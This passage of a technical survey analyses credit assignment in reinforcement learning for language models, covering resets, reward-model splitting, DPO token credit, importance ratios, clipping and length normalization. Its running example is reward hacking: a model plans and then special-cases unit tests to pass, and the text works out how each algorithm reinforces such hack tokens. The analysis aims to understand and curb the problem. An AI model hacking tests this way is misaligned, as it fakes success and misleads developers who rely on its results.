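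Lowering the discount $\gamma$ limits how far back the reward reaches in the same way, but it also changes the training objective. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rewarded response is worth about 1% more for each token removed, so training favors shorter successful responses even with a perfect critic. This is a good reason to leave $\gamma$ at 1 and adjust only $\lambda$.

Opinions differ on how well critics work for language models. Ahmadian and colleagues had trouble with low values of $\lambda$, as one would expect with a poor critic, and Zhang describes the quality of learned token-level baselines as still debated.

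### Resampling from an intermediate point

The most direct way to estimate a value is to stop partway through a response, let the model finish it many times and average the rewards. This needs no critic, but it takes a lot of compute. Estimating the plan's advantage of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 40 continuations from the prompt and 40 from the end of the plan. Doing the same at every position of a 500-token response would take about 20,000 continuations.

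Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, spend a much smaller budget at a single point. Their method, Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), has the model write its reasoning as a list of numbered steps. Training on one prompt then goes as follows:

1. The model writes responses until one fails. The failed response serves only as a source for the restart.
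2. The same model reads the failed response and names the first wrong step.
3. The software cuts the text just before that step, and the model writes four new continuations from there. It also writes four ordinary responses from the prompt.
4. Each group of four gets GRPO advantages from its own average. In the restarted group, only the new text contributes to the update.

The average reward of the restarted group estimates the value at the cut, so the new text gets credit only for what happens after it. SRPO still gives every token in the new text the same advantage. It has to mask the shared opening because it divides each continuation's update by its length, which would keep the advantages from canceling there.

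Unlike a better baseline, SRPO also changes the expected update, because the model trains more often from the middle of its own failed attempts than it would if it always started at the prompt. Samanta and colleagues intend this change, and prove that if an oracle could identify the states where a clearly better action is available, and these made up a fraction $p$ of the states the model visits, restarting only from them would reduce the number of samples required by a factor of $1/p^2$, or 100 when $p = 0.1$. The theorem covers one step of an idealized algorithm, and SRPO replaces the oracle with the model's own guess.

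The researchers trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems, with about eight responses per prompt for every method and three seeds. As a control, they ran a version that restarts from a random step. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B and six of ten for OLMo-3-7B. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | Random restart | SRPO |
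|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

These results are hard to attribute to better credit estimates. The Qwen model did not improve on the kind of problem it trained on, but its physics score rose by 19 points. Random restarts produced most of that gain, so for Qwen, finding the right step mattered less than restarting at all. For OLMo, the choice of step seems to matter more, but the random-restart scores varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of nearly 26 points on CommonsenseQA.

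The coding experiment gives clearer evidence. On 383 LiveCodeBench problems, with separate unit tests for training and evaluation, SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast as GRPO, and random restarts did no better than GRPO. Samanta and colleagues also compared the restart points with Claude Opus 4.5's judgement of where each failed solution first went wrong. About half of the restarts came at or before that step, and at least one of the four continuations from these succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% for later restarts, which kept the error. Part of this gap may come from position alone, since an earlier restart leaves more of the solution to redo. A control that restarted at random steps but matched SRPO's usual positions would separate the two effects.

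### Splitting a reward model's score

A reward model can score an unfinished text as easily as a finished one, although its training covers only finished ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use this to give each token its own reward, the change in the score when that token arrives:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. RED needs no extra training, and its formula has the same form as the one for token advantages. But the score of an unfinished response may not equal the expected score of the finished one, because nothing in the reward model's training ties the score of "Yes, Walter" to the scores of the answers that begin that way.

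For the plain policy gradient, this hardly matters. The return-to-go from token $t$ is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{L} \tilde r_k = R(x,y) - R(x, y_{<t}),$$

which is the whole-response reward minus a baseline that depends only on the earlier text. However poor the partial scores are, the expected update stays the same. The split can only change the noise or, in PPO, the critic's task and the bias that comes from its errors. A perfect critic would cancel the split entirely.

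After PPO training on the Nectar question-answering data, GPT-4 preferred the trained LLaMA-7B model to its starting point 59.5% of the time with RED and 33.5% without it. For two newer models, RED raised losses about as much as wins. With LLaMA3-8B, wins rose from 38.0% to 44.5% and losses from 25.5% to 31.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. RED also raised the reward-model score of RLOO, which is puzzling because the update should be identical with and without RED. RLOO normally adds up a response's rewards, and the prompt's score is the same for every response in the group. Perhaps the implementation computed returns token by token, or the difference was chance.

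#### Rewards for segments

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, train a reward model to score each segment of a response. They cut the response wherever the starting model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, as measured by its entropy. Most segments are short phrases, though some reach about twenty tokens. To train the reward model, they average the segment scores in each response and use the averages to predict which of two whole responses the annotator preferred. During PPO, they divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

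They compared this with rewards for whole responses, sentences and single tokens, training a separate reward model for each. The scores for Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, were:

| Unit that gets a reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9 | 25.1 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 |
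| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| Segment, scored by the whole-response reward model | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Whole response, scored by the segment reward model | 27.2 | 30.9 |

Scoring by segment also gave the best results for a Phi3.1 model and for Llama-3-8B. When an ordinary reward model scored the segments, however, the result was worse than no training at all. Each segment seems to have kept its full score, so a response could be rewarded repeatedly for the same good opening. RED avoids this by subtracting the previous score.

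The segment method also changes the total reward, not just how it is distributed. Its reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, while PPO maximizes their sum, so a longer response with positive segment scores earns more. Yin and colleagues rescale the scores according to their position in the text, which had a larger effect than the choice of unit. With simpler rescaling or none, the segment method scored between 17.3% and 20.3% on AlpacaEval, well below whole-response rewards. The four-point lead of segments over whole responses is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the unit alone.

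### Reward-model gradients

A reward model is a neural network, so one can also ask how its score would change if the input at some position changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network answers this for every token. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, turn the answer into credit. Their method, DATC, estimates for each candidate token $b$ at position $t$ a number $C_t(b)$, the predicted change in score from putting $b$ there instead of an average candidate. The credit for the token $a$ that the model actually wrote is

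$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Bigl[p_t(a)\,C_t(a) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2\, C_t(b)\Bigr],$$

where $p_t$ contains the model's probabilities and $\sigma$ is the scale by which GRPO divides its rewards. If there are only two candidates, this reduces to $2p(1-p)\,C_t(a)/\sigma$, with $p = p_t(a)$. A token that the model was almost certain to write gets almost no credit, since an update could barely change its probability.

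DATC then multiplies the response's advantage $A$ by a weight for each token. The weights grow with $A d_t$, lie between 0.25 and 4 in the main experiments, and average 1 over the response. Training therefore reinforces the helpful tokens more in a good response and suppresses the harmful tokens more in a bad one.

DATC's gradient measures what would happen if one token were different and the rest of the response stayed the same, whereas the token advantage lets the model write a new continuation. Suppose a reward model scored the coding example on its code alone. Replacing the plan while keeping the hack would leave the score unchanged, so DATC would give the plan a credit of about zero, although its true advantage is 0.4. The weights are also always positive and average 1, so they redistribute the broadcast advantage without splitting it into parts that add up to $A$. Because each weight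 depends on the token that the model drew, it is not a baseline, so DATC, unlike RED with a plain policy gradient, changes the expected update.

Hu and colleagues trained four models on 2,000 prompts with eight responses each, using the same reward model and settings for DATC and GRPO. DATC had the higher average on every metric and added 6% to 9% to the computing time. Its results, averaged over three seeds, include these win rates in percent:

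| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

The gains for Qwen3-14B instruct are smaller than the standard deviation between DATC's seeds, but those for the Qwen base model are large, and human evaluators agreed with the automatic judges. Seven evaluators picked the best of four anonymous responses to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 17%, another gradient-based method 15% and RED 3%.

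The most informative experiment used a clean control that few of the other studies offer: it shuffled DATC's weights among the tokens of each response, keeping the same set of weights but assigning them to the wrong tokens. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 49.6% to 32.6%, below plain GRPO. Uneven weights alone therefore do not help, and the gain depends on which tokens receive which weights.

### Direct preference optimization

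Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's preference formula with the reward replaced by the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model. The substitution works because the odds formula from the multiplication experiment implies that, for the best policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the reward $R$ equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Both responses share the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

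#### The token-level reading

DPO's derivation treats the whole response as one action. But the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, and each of these has a meaning of its own. With a terminal reward, define

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[\exp(R/\beta) \mid s\bigr],$$

an average over the ways the reference model might complete the text $s$, with extra weight on completions that earn a high reward. To find $\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)$, add up the probabilities of all the responses that continue with $y_t$ and divide by the total for all responses that pass through $s_t$. The result is

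$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

So the log-ratio of a token is again a change in value, but with $V^*$ in place of the ordinary average under the current model. In the coding example with $\beta = 0.5$, $V^*$ is 0.41 at the prompt, 0.79 after the plan and 1 after the hack. A perfectly trained DPO model would therefore assign 0.38 to the plan, 0.21 to the hack and 0 to the sign-off. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the more general version, in which tokens can also have their own rewards.

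This credit describes the optimum, not the updates that lead to it. The gradient of DPO's loss multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)$ by a single number, broadcast to every token in the response, and multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$ by the same number with the opposite sign. If both responses begin with the same tokens, the log-ratios of those tokens appear in both sums and cancel, so the pair has no direct effect on the shared opening. A pair can therefore teach the model whether to write an opening plan only if one response has the plan and the other lacks it.

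With every possible pair and unlimited training, whole-response comparisons would fix the token log-ratios uniquely, because the probabilities at each position have to sum to 1. But real datasets have perhaps one pair per prompt. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that a large gap between two whole responses does not guarantee any gap between their openings. When they had models complete the openings of 1,000 pairs, the difference in quality appeared early and then grew more and more slowly.

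Their remedy is to cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.9% to 24.7%. For a Llama-3 instruct model, it rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the ordinary win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and the Arena-Hard score from 36.3% to 29.1%. Both models wrote shorter answers afterwards. Cutting the pairs to equal length removes any preference for longer responses from the data, so the gains may come as much from removing that preference as from better credit for openings.

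The original evidence that DPO learns to assign credit to individual tokens was a demonstration. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, then edited a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed mainly at these two false statements. The researchers called this result qualitative and asked for larger studies.

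#### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, put the signal to use. Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) first trains a model with DPO and freezes it. A second model then trains with PPO, and each token it writes earns

$$\beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

along with the usual KL penalty. A small reward model adds a score for the whole response at the last token, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

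If the DPO model were exactly optimal, its rewards from token $t$ onward would add up to $(\beta_1/\beta)\,(R(x,y) - V^*(s_t))$. Apart from the constant factor, this is the whole-response reward minus a baseline, as in RED. In practice the DPO model is imperfect, so RTO also optimizes a somewhat different total reward.

With Llama-3-8B, RTO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.0% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.5% for PPO and 17.4% for DPO. It also matched PPO with an eighth of the data. PPO used a single 8-billion-parameter reward model, whereas RTO combined the DPO model's signal with a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The two methods therefore differ in the source of the reward as well as in how it is distributed across tokens.

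Zhong and colleagues also argue from theory that the token formulation is better. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner that receives only total rewards may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. A learner that receives a reward for each token may need to try far fewer. In their example, with two tokens and a length of three, the first learner needs eight tries and the second needs four. But the second learner is given more information. The argument assumes that someone already knows the correct reward for each token, and treating each token as an action does not provide those rewards.

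### Do good scores mean correct credit?

Most of these studies judge credit by how well the trained model performs, which is weak evidence that each token got the right credit. Li and colleagues tested RED by adding random noise to every token's reward, as large as the natural spread of rewards within the response, and adjusting the last reward to keep the total the same. RED still beat PPO with a single final reward. They present this as robustness, and I agree, because independent noise averages out over many responses. But it also means that a model can score well when much of the credit for any given token is wrong.

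Benchmark scores also depend on the rest of the setup. RED improved on PPO in its original experiments, but when Hu and colleagues paired it with Qwen3-14B base and their own reward model, its AlpacaEval win rate was 13.2%, compared with 37.4% for GRPO. Either that reward model's partial scores are worse or RED fits that training setup badly, and we can't tell which from the benchmark numbers.

A more decisive test would measure credit directly, by applying Zhang's definition of responsibility to a sample of tokens, drawing each substitute from the model itself, and comparing the measured differences in reward with the method's estimates. Zhang argues that critics, reward models and log-ratios remain proxies until someone has calibrated them in some such way. DATC compared its predicted improvement with the effect of real parameter updates in 100 batches and found a correlation of about 0.6.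 But it calculated both quantities from the same reward-model gradients, so the comparison would miss any influence a token has through the text that follows it.

Even this kind of test is noisy, because feeding a partial response back into a model does not restore the exact numerical state in which the model first wrote it. Zhang therefore recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much they differ by chance. The problem can be worse for agents, because the transcript may leave out something that affects the outcome. Suppose a server is in one of two hidden states, the agent somehow always picks the command that matches the state, and every attempt succeeds. Zhang shows that two opposite explanations can fit such a record equally well, one in which a given command raises the average reward by a half and one in which it lowers it by a half. No method that uses only the transcript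 and the reward can distinguish them, so a developer would have to restore the server to the same state and try the other command.

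## Reused samples, clipping and length normalization

The whole-response and token formulations give the same expected update only if the model in training wrote the responses. Developers often take several gradient steps on each batch, so a slightly different model wrote the responses used in the later steps. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* points out that in systems that sample and train at the same time, several versions of the model may each write part of one response. The two formulations first lead to different updates when developers correct for this difference between models.

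### The importance ratio of a response

Responses from an old model can stand in for responses from the new one if each gets the right weight. For any quantity $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\bigl[w(y)\, f(y)\bigr], \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the importance ratio of token $t$. Because $w(y)$ is a product, small differences compound. If the new model gave every token of a 500-token response a 1% higher probability, the response's ratio would be about 145. If it gave every token a 1% lower probability, the ratio would be about 0.007. Real token ratios go both ways and partly cancel, but a few responses with enormous ratios can still dominate the average.

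Token methods avoid this by multiplying each token's gradient by $w_t$ alone.

### The token objective as an approximation

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a December 2025 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, justifies this shortcut. Write each token ratio as $w_t = 1 + \delta_t$. Then

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i \delta_j + \dots \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t.$$

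The last step drops every product of two or more $\delta$s. Now multiply by the reward and differentiate. The 1 disappears, and the gradient of $\delta_t$ is $w_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(y) R\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\Bigl[R \sum_{t=1}^{L} w_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

The left side is the exact gradient of the expected reward, and the right side is the token update.

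The approximation needs the deviations to be small in total, not just one by one. With 500 tokens and $\delta_t = 0.0001$ throughout, the exact ratio is 1.051 and the approximation gives 1.050. With $\delta_t = 0.01$, the exact ratio is 145 and the approximation gives 6. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, bound the resulting error in the gradient for one response by

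$$|A|\,(e^{D} - 1) \sum_t \bigl\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\bigr\|, \qquad D = \sum_t |\log w_t|.$$

The factor $e^D - 1$ is about 0.05 in the first case above and 144 in the second. The bound is a worst case, because deviations in opposite directions add up in $D$ but partly cancel in the real error. But a 10,000-token response whose token ratios are off by 0.1% has $D = 10$, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

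#### What token ratios optimize instead

Han and Hu prove that unclipped response ratios give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. Unclipped token ratios instead give an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a surrogate objective, which scores each token choice as if the old model had written everything before it and would write everything after it.

In the coding example, suppose training has raised the probability of a hack after a plan from 0.6 to 0.9 since the model wrote the batch. The gradient for the plan's logit should now be $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.128$. Token ratios still give 0.08, because the plan's ratio is 1 and only 60% of the plans in the old batch led to a hack. If training has instead raised the probability of the plan from 0.2 to 0.4, the gradient for a hack after a plan should double to 0.096, but token ratios leave it at 0.048. In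 both cases the token update has the right sign but is too small until the next batch arrives.

#### Tests on a large model

The Qwen team tested the approximation on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The approximation is less reliable for such models because an update can change which sub-networks a token goes through. In an earlier experiment with a similar model, about 10% of the sub-networks used for a given response changed after a single gradient step.

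On fresh samples, the plain token update was the most stable and most accurate variant, provided it corrected for numerical differences between the sampling and training software. Without that correction, training soon collapsed. With two or four gradient steps per batch, training also collapsed early unless it used both clipping and Routing Replay, which reuses the routing from sampling time. These runs show that the token update can work well while the deviations stay small, but they include no comparison with response ratios.

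### Clipping by token

GRPO computes one advantage $A$ for the whole response but keeps a ratio for each token. Its objective for one response is

$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \min\bigl(w_t A,\; \operatorname{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\bigr),$$

usually with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If $A$ is positive and $w_t$ exceeds 1.2, the expression no longer depends on $w_t$, so the token gets no update. The same happens if $A$ is negative and $w_t$ is below 0.8. Nothing limits the other two combinations. As *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) emphasizes, a token in a failed response can have an arbitrarily high ratio and receive a correspondingly strong push downward.

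The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with probability 0.01, which reaches the limit at 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible. According to *DCPO* (2025), a token whose probability starts above about 0.83 can never reach the upper limit. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in rewarded responses included "Wait" and "Instead", which can open a new line of reasoning, as well as ordinary tokens such as "the" and "1".

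DAPO therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28. In the paper's stepwise comparison, this increased the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 36 to 38.

This implies that token clipping slows a rare exploit more than a common one. If the limit held exactly, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 would take at least 22 batches with a limit of 1.2, and at least 16 with a limit of 1.28. In practice, a single step can overshoot the limit, and updates to other tokens also change the probability through shared parameters. This is an inference from the clipping rule, since the DAPO experiments measured accuracy, entropy and length, not exploits.

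Clipping also does not limit the size of the advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that one success among 16 responses gets an advantage of 3.87 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, compared with 1 when half of the responses succeed. Without the division, the two values would be 0.94 and 0.5. On a coding task where honest attempts fail, a single successful hack among 16 responses would get the advantage of 3.87. Clipping would not reduce it at the first step on a fresh batch, because every ratio is then close to 1.

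### Clipping by response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argued that GRPO's token ratios are a mistake. A ratio corrects a distribution only when one averages over many samples, they wrote, and each next-token distribution yields just one. They concluded that a reward for the whole response calls for a ratio for the whole response. Their algorithm, GSPO, uses

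$$s(y) = w(y)^{1/L} = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log w_t\Bigr),$$

and clips the response as a unit. Either all of its tokens get an update, with the same weight, or none do.

The root keeps $s(y)$ in a narrow range for responses of any length, but $s(y)$ is then no longer an importance ratio. A 500-token response with a true ratio of 145 has $s(y) = 1.01$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GSPO theoretically correct for old samples, but that is true only of $w(y)$, not of its root.

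The clipping range is tiny. Zheng and colleagues allowed $s(y)$ to fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, and *SAEPO* (2026) uses the same values. A rewarded response that stays under the upper limit therefore has a weight of at most 1.0004, so the ratio mainly determines whether a response contributes to the update. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the weight but keeping the clipping, and the learning curves mostly overlapped.

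Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with four gradient steps per batch. For the same compute, GSPO reached higher training rewards and better scores in mathematics and programming, even though it discarded about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did. It also worked without Routing Replay, which GRPO needed. The researchers took the result as evidence that GRPO's token gradients are noisy. The strict limit may instead have helped by keeping training close to fresh samples. The Qwen team's own December paper fits that reading, because the team stabilized a token method by keeping the two models close. They clipped by token, however, and left whole-response clipping for future work.

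*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) describes two drawbacks of clipping whole responses. When a response leaves the clipping range, all its tokens lose their updates, including those whose probabilities have barely changed. A response inside the range can still contain large local changes that average out. *HISPO* (2026) proposes a compromise that works at the level of spans, using entropy to divide the response.

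### Ratios for the text so far

In May 2026, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, proposed weighting token $t$ by the ratio of all the text up to and including it:

$$c_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} w_k.$$

The weight $c_t$ corrects for how likely the new model is to reach this point in the text, which GRPO's ratio does not do. Unlike the full response ratio, it leaves out later tokens, whose ratios average 1 given the text so far. Zhang and colleagues prove that $c_t$ gives an unbiased gradient if each token has its true advantage, and that it varies less than the full ratio. For nearly fresh samples, its variance at token 10 of a 1,000-token response is about a hundredth of the full ratio's.

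CTPO, the algorithm they trained, gives every token the group-relative reward instead of its true advantage, so the proof does not cover it. In the coding example, $c_t$ gives the correct 0.096 for the hack after the plan has become more common. But it gives 0.08 instead of 0.128 for the plan after the hack has become more likely, because the old model wrote the ending that determined the reward. Only the full response ratio gives the correct value in both cases.

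Because the spread of $\log c_t$ grows roughly with $\sqrt{t}$, CTPO widens its clipping limits at the same rate, with a lower limit of $e^{-0.025\sqrt{t}}$ and an upper limit of $e^{0.05\sqrt{t}}$. A fixed range of 0.5 to 5 clipped almost no early tokens and up to 20% of late ones, while the widening range clipped 5% to 10% throughout.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python. Average accuracy on four competition benchmarks, in percent, was:

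| Model | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.2 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |

With the fixed clipping range, CTPO scored 55.7 on the larger model, level with GSPO, so most of its advantage on that model came from the clipping schedule rather than the new ratio. About three quarters of the schedule's gain came from one benchmark, AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

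### One hack token under each rule

A rewarded response might have 100 tokens, one of which carries out the hack. If earlier steps on the same batch have tripled that token's probability and left the others unchanged, its ratio is 3 and the other 99 have a ratio of 1. The length-averaged ratio is then $3^{1/100} \approx 1.011$.

| Rule | Hack token | Other 99 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, upper limit 1.2 | No update | Reinforced |
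| GSPO, upper limit 1.0004 | No update | No update |
| GSPO, upper limit 1.2 | Reinforced | Reinforced |
| CTPO, hack at position 50 | No update | The 49 before the hack reinforced, the 50 after it not |

The two GSPO rows give opposite results because they use different clipping ranges. Zheng and colleagues' published range excludes this response by a wide margin. With one token at a ratio of 3, the response would have to be about 2,750 tokens long to fall within that range. The sample configuration in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets the range to 0.2, GRPO's usual value, which would keep the response. Under CTPO, the outcome depends on the token's position, because the limit rises from 1.42 at token 50 to 3 at around token 483.

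In GRPO's row, only the token that produced the reward gets no update. The clip does not undo the tripling that has already happened, though, and the ratio returns to 1 with the next batch. If the other 99 tokens include a plan to hack, reinforcing them also keeps making the hack more likely.

In a failed response, none of these rules would clip the ratio of 3. GRPO would push the token down with three times the usual weight, and GSPO would push down all 100 tokens with a weight of 1.011. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) derives this asymmetry for GSPO, where a run of tokens that have become more likely can remove a rewarded response from the update but strengthens the penalty on a failed one.

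All of this follows from the formulas. The experiments with GSPO and CTPO measured accuracy and stability but did not track hack spans. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) is one of the few papers that measures hacking itself. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to exploit a deliberate loophole under both RLOO and GRPO, but the experiment was not designed to compare how fast the hack spread under each.

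### Clipping and incidental text

On fresh samples, broadcasting adds only noise to the sign-off. Clipping can turn some of that noise into a steady push. After a hack, the sign-off has a probability of 0.9 and the advantage is 0.8. Suppose noise in the first steps on a batch lowers the sign-off's probability to 0.85. Its ratio is then 0.94, and the ratio for leaving it out is $0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5$. Without clipping, the expected push on the sign-off's logit is

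$$0.8 \times (0.9 \times 0.944 \times 0.15 - 0.1 \times 1.5 \times 0.85) = 0.$$

A token clip at 1.2 removes the second term, leaving a push of about +0.10. If noise instead raises the sign-off's probability to 0.95, the ratios are 1.06 with the sign-off and 0.5 without it. Only the upper limit applies when the advantage is positive, and neither ratio exceeds it, so the clip removes nothing and the expected push stays at zero. The clip limits how much the rarer choice can gain within a batch, but not how much it can lose. In a 100-token response whose other ratios are 1, GSPO's published range would take effect in both cases. It would drop the rewarded responses without the sign-off in the first case and those with it in the second, so the remaining push would move the sign-off's probability back toward 0.9 each time.

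Exact token-level credit would prevent these pushes, so once a developer reuses samples, broadcasting can do more than add noise.

Experiments with random rewards offer some support. When the reward is random, none of the text affects it, so unclipped updates would push the model in no particular direction on average. Yet *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipped training on random rewards consistently lowered entropy, meaning the models concentrated on fewer choices. The paper attributes the decrease to the upper limit and finds that the lower limit raises entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews conflicting evidence on whether this bias also teaches models anything useful. It is still an inference that a real model's sign-offs would drift in this way.

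Han and Hu prove that after clipping the ratios, the weighted gradient no longer averages zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels this effect for response ratios, because there is only one such average per prompt. A bias remains with token ratios, because the average depends on the text so far, which differs between responses. Their remedy, score centering, subtracts the average over the vocabulary at each position. The theorem covers clips that depend only on the ratio. The clip in GRPO and GSPO also depends on the sign of the advantage, so the theorem does not rule out the effect on the sign-off, even with response ratios.

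Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about GRPO in *SeeUPO*. PPO with a perfect critic guarantees that an idealized update never lowers the expected reward. Group-relative advantages break this guarantee at the token level, because every token gets the response's advantage, which differs from the token's true advantage by $V(s_t) - V(x)$. This difference averages out in the plain policy gradient, but not when the update is clipped. If a single response is treated as one action, the guarantee holds as long as the algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The published version of GSPO does divide by it.

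### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. On fresh samples, this is equivalent to dividing the advantage $R - b$ by the response length $L$. GSPO and CTPO also divide by length.

If a 10-token hack appears in two rewarded responses with the same advantage $A$, each hack token gets a weight of $A/100$ in a response of 100 tokens and $A/1000$ in a response of 1,000. The same exploit therefore gets a tenth of the weight when a long chain of reasoning surrounds it. If special-casing the tests takes 50 tokens, a general solution takes 500 and both pass, each token of the hack gets ten times the weight of each token of the general solution.

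Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that dividing by response length favors short responses among correct ones and long responses among incorrect ones, because each token in a long incorrect response carries less of the penalty. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it. Their correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and no longer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

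They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both versions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began rising more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers much shorter, without reducing accuracy. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) likewise found that a GRPO-like method produced longer outputs when it trained on incorrect responses as well as correct ones. When the Qwen team added the division to its own token method, training remained stable but performance fell.

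DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a pattern gets the same weight in a long response as in a short one from the same group. That weight still depends on the group's total length, which Dr. GRPO avoids by dividing by a constant. In DAPO's stepwise comparison, the change raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42, but DAPO also reports that it made training more stable and growth in length healthier.

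Dividing by each response's own length also breaks the cancellation on shared openings. Suppose a hack passes in 100 tokens and an honest attempt fails after 1,000, and both start with "Let me look at the tests". Their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. The net weight on the opening is

$$\frac{0.5}{100} - \frac{0.5}{1000} = 0.0045,$$

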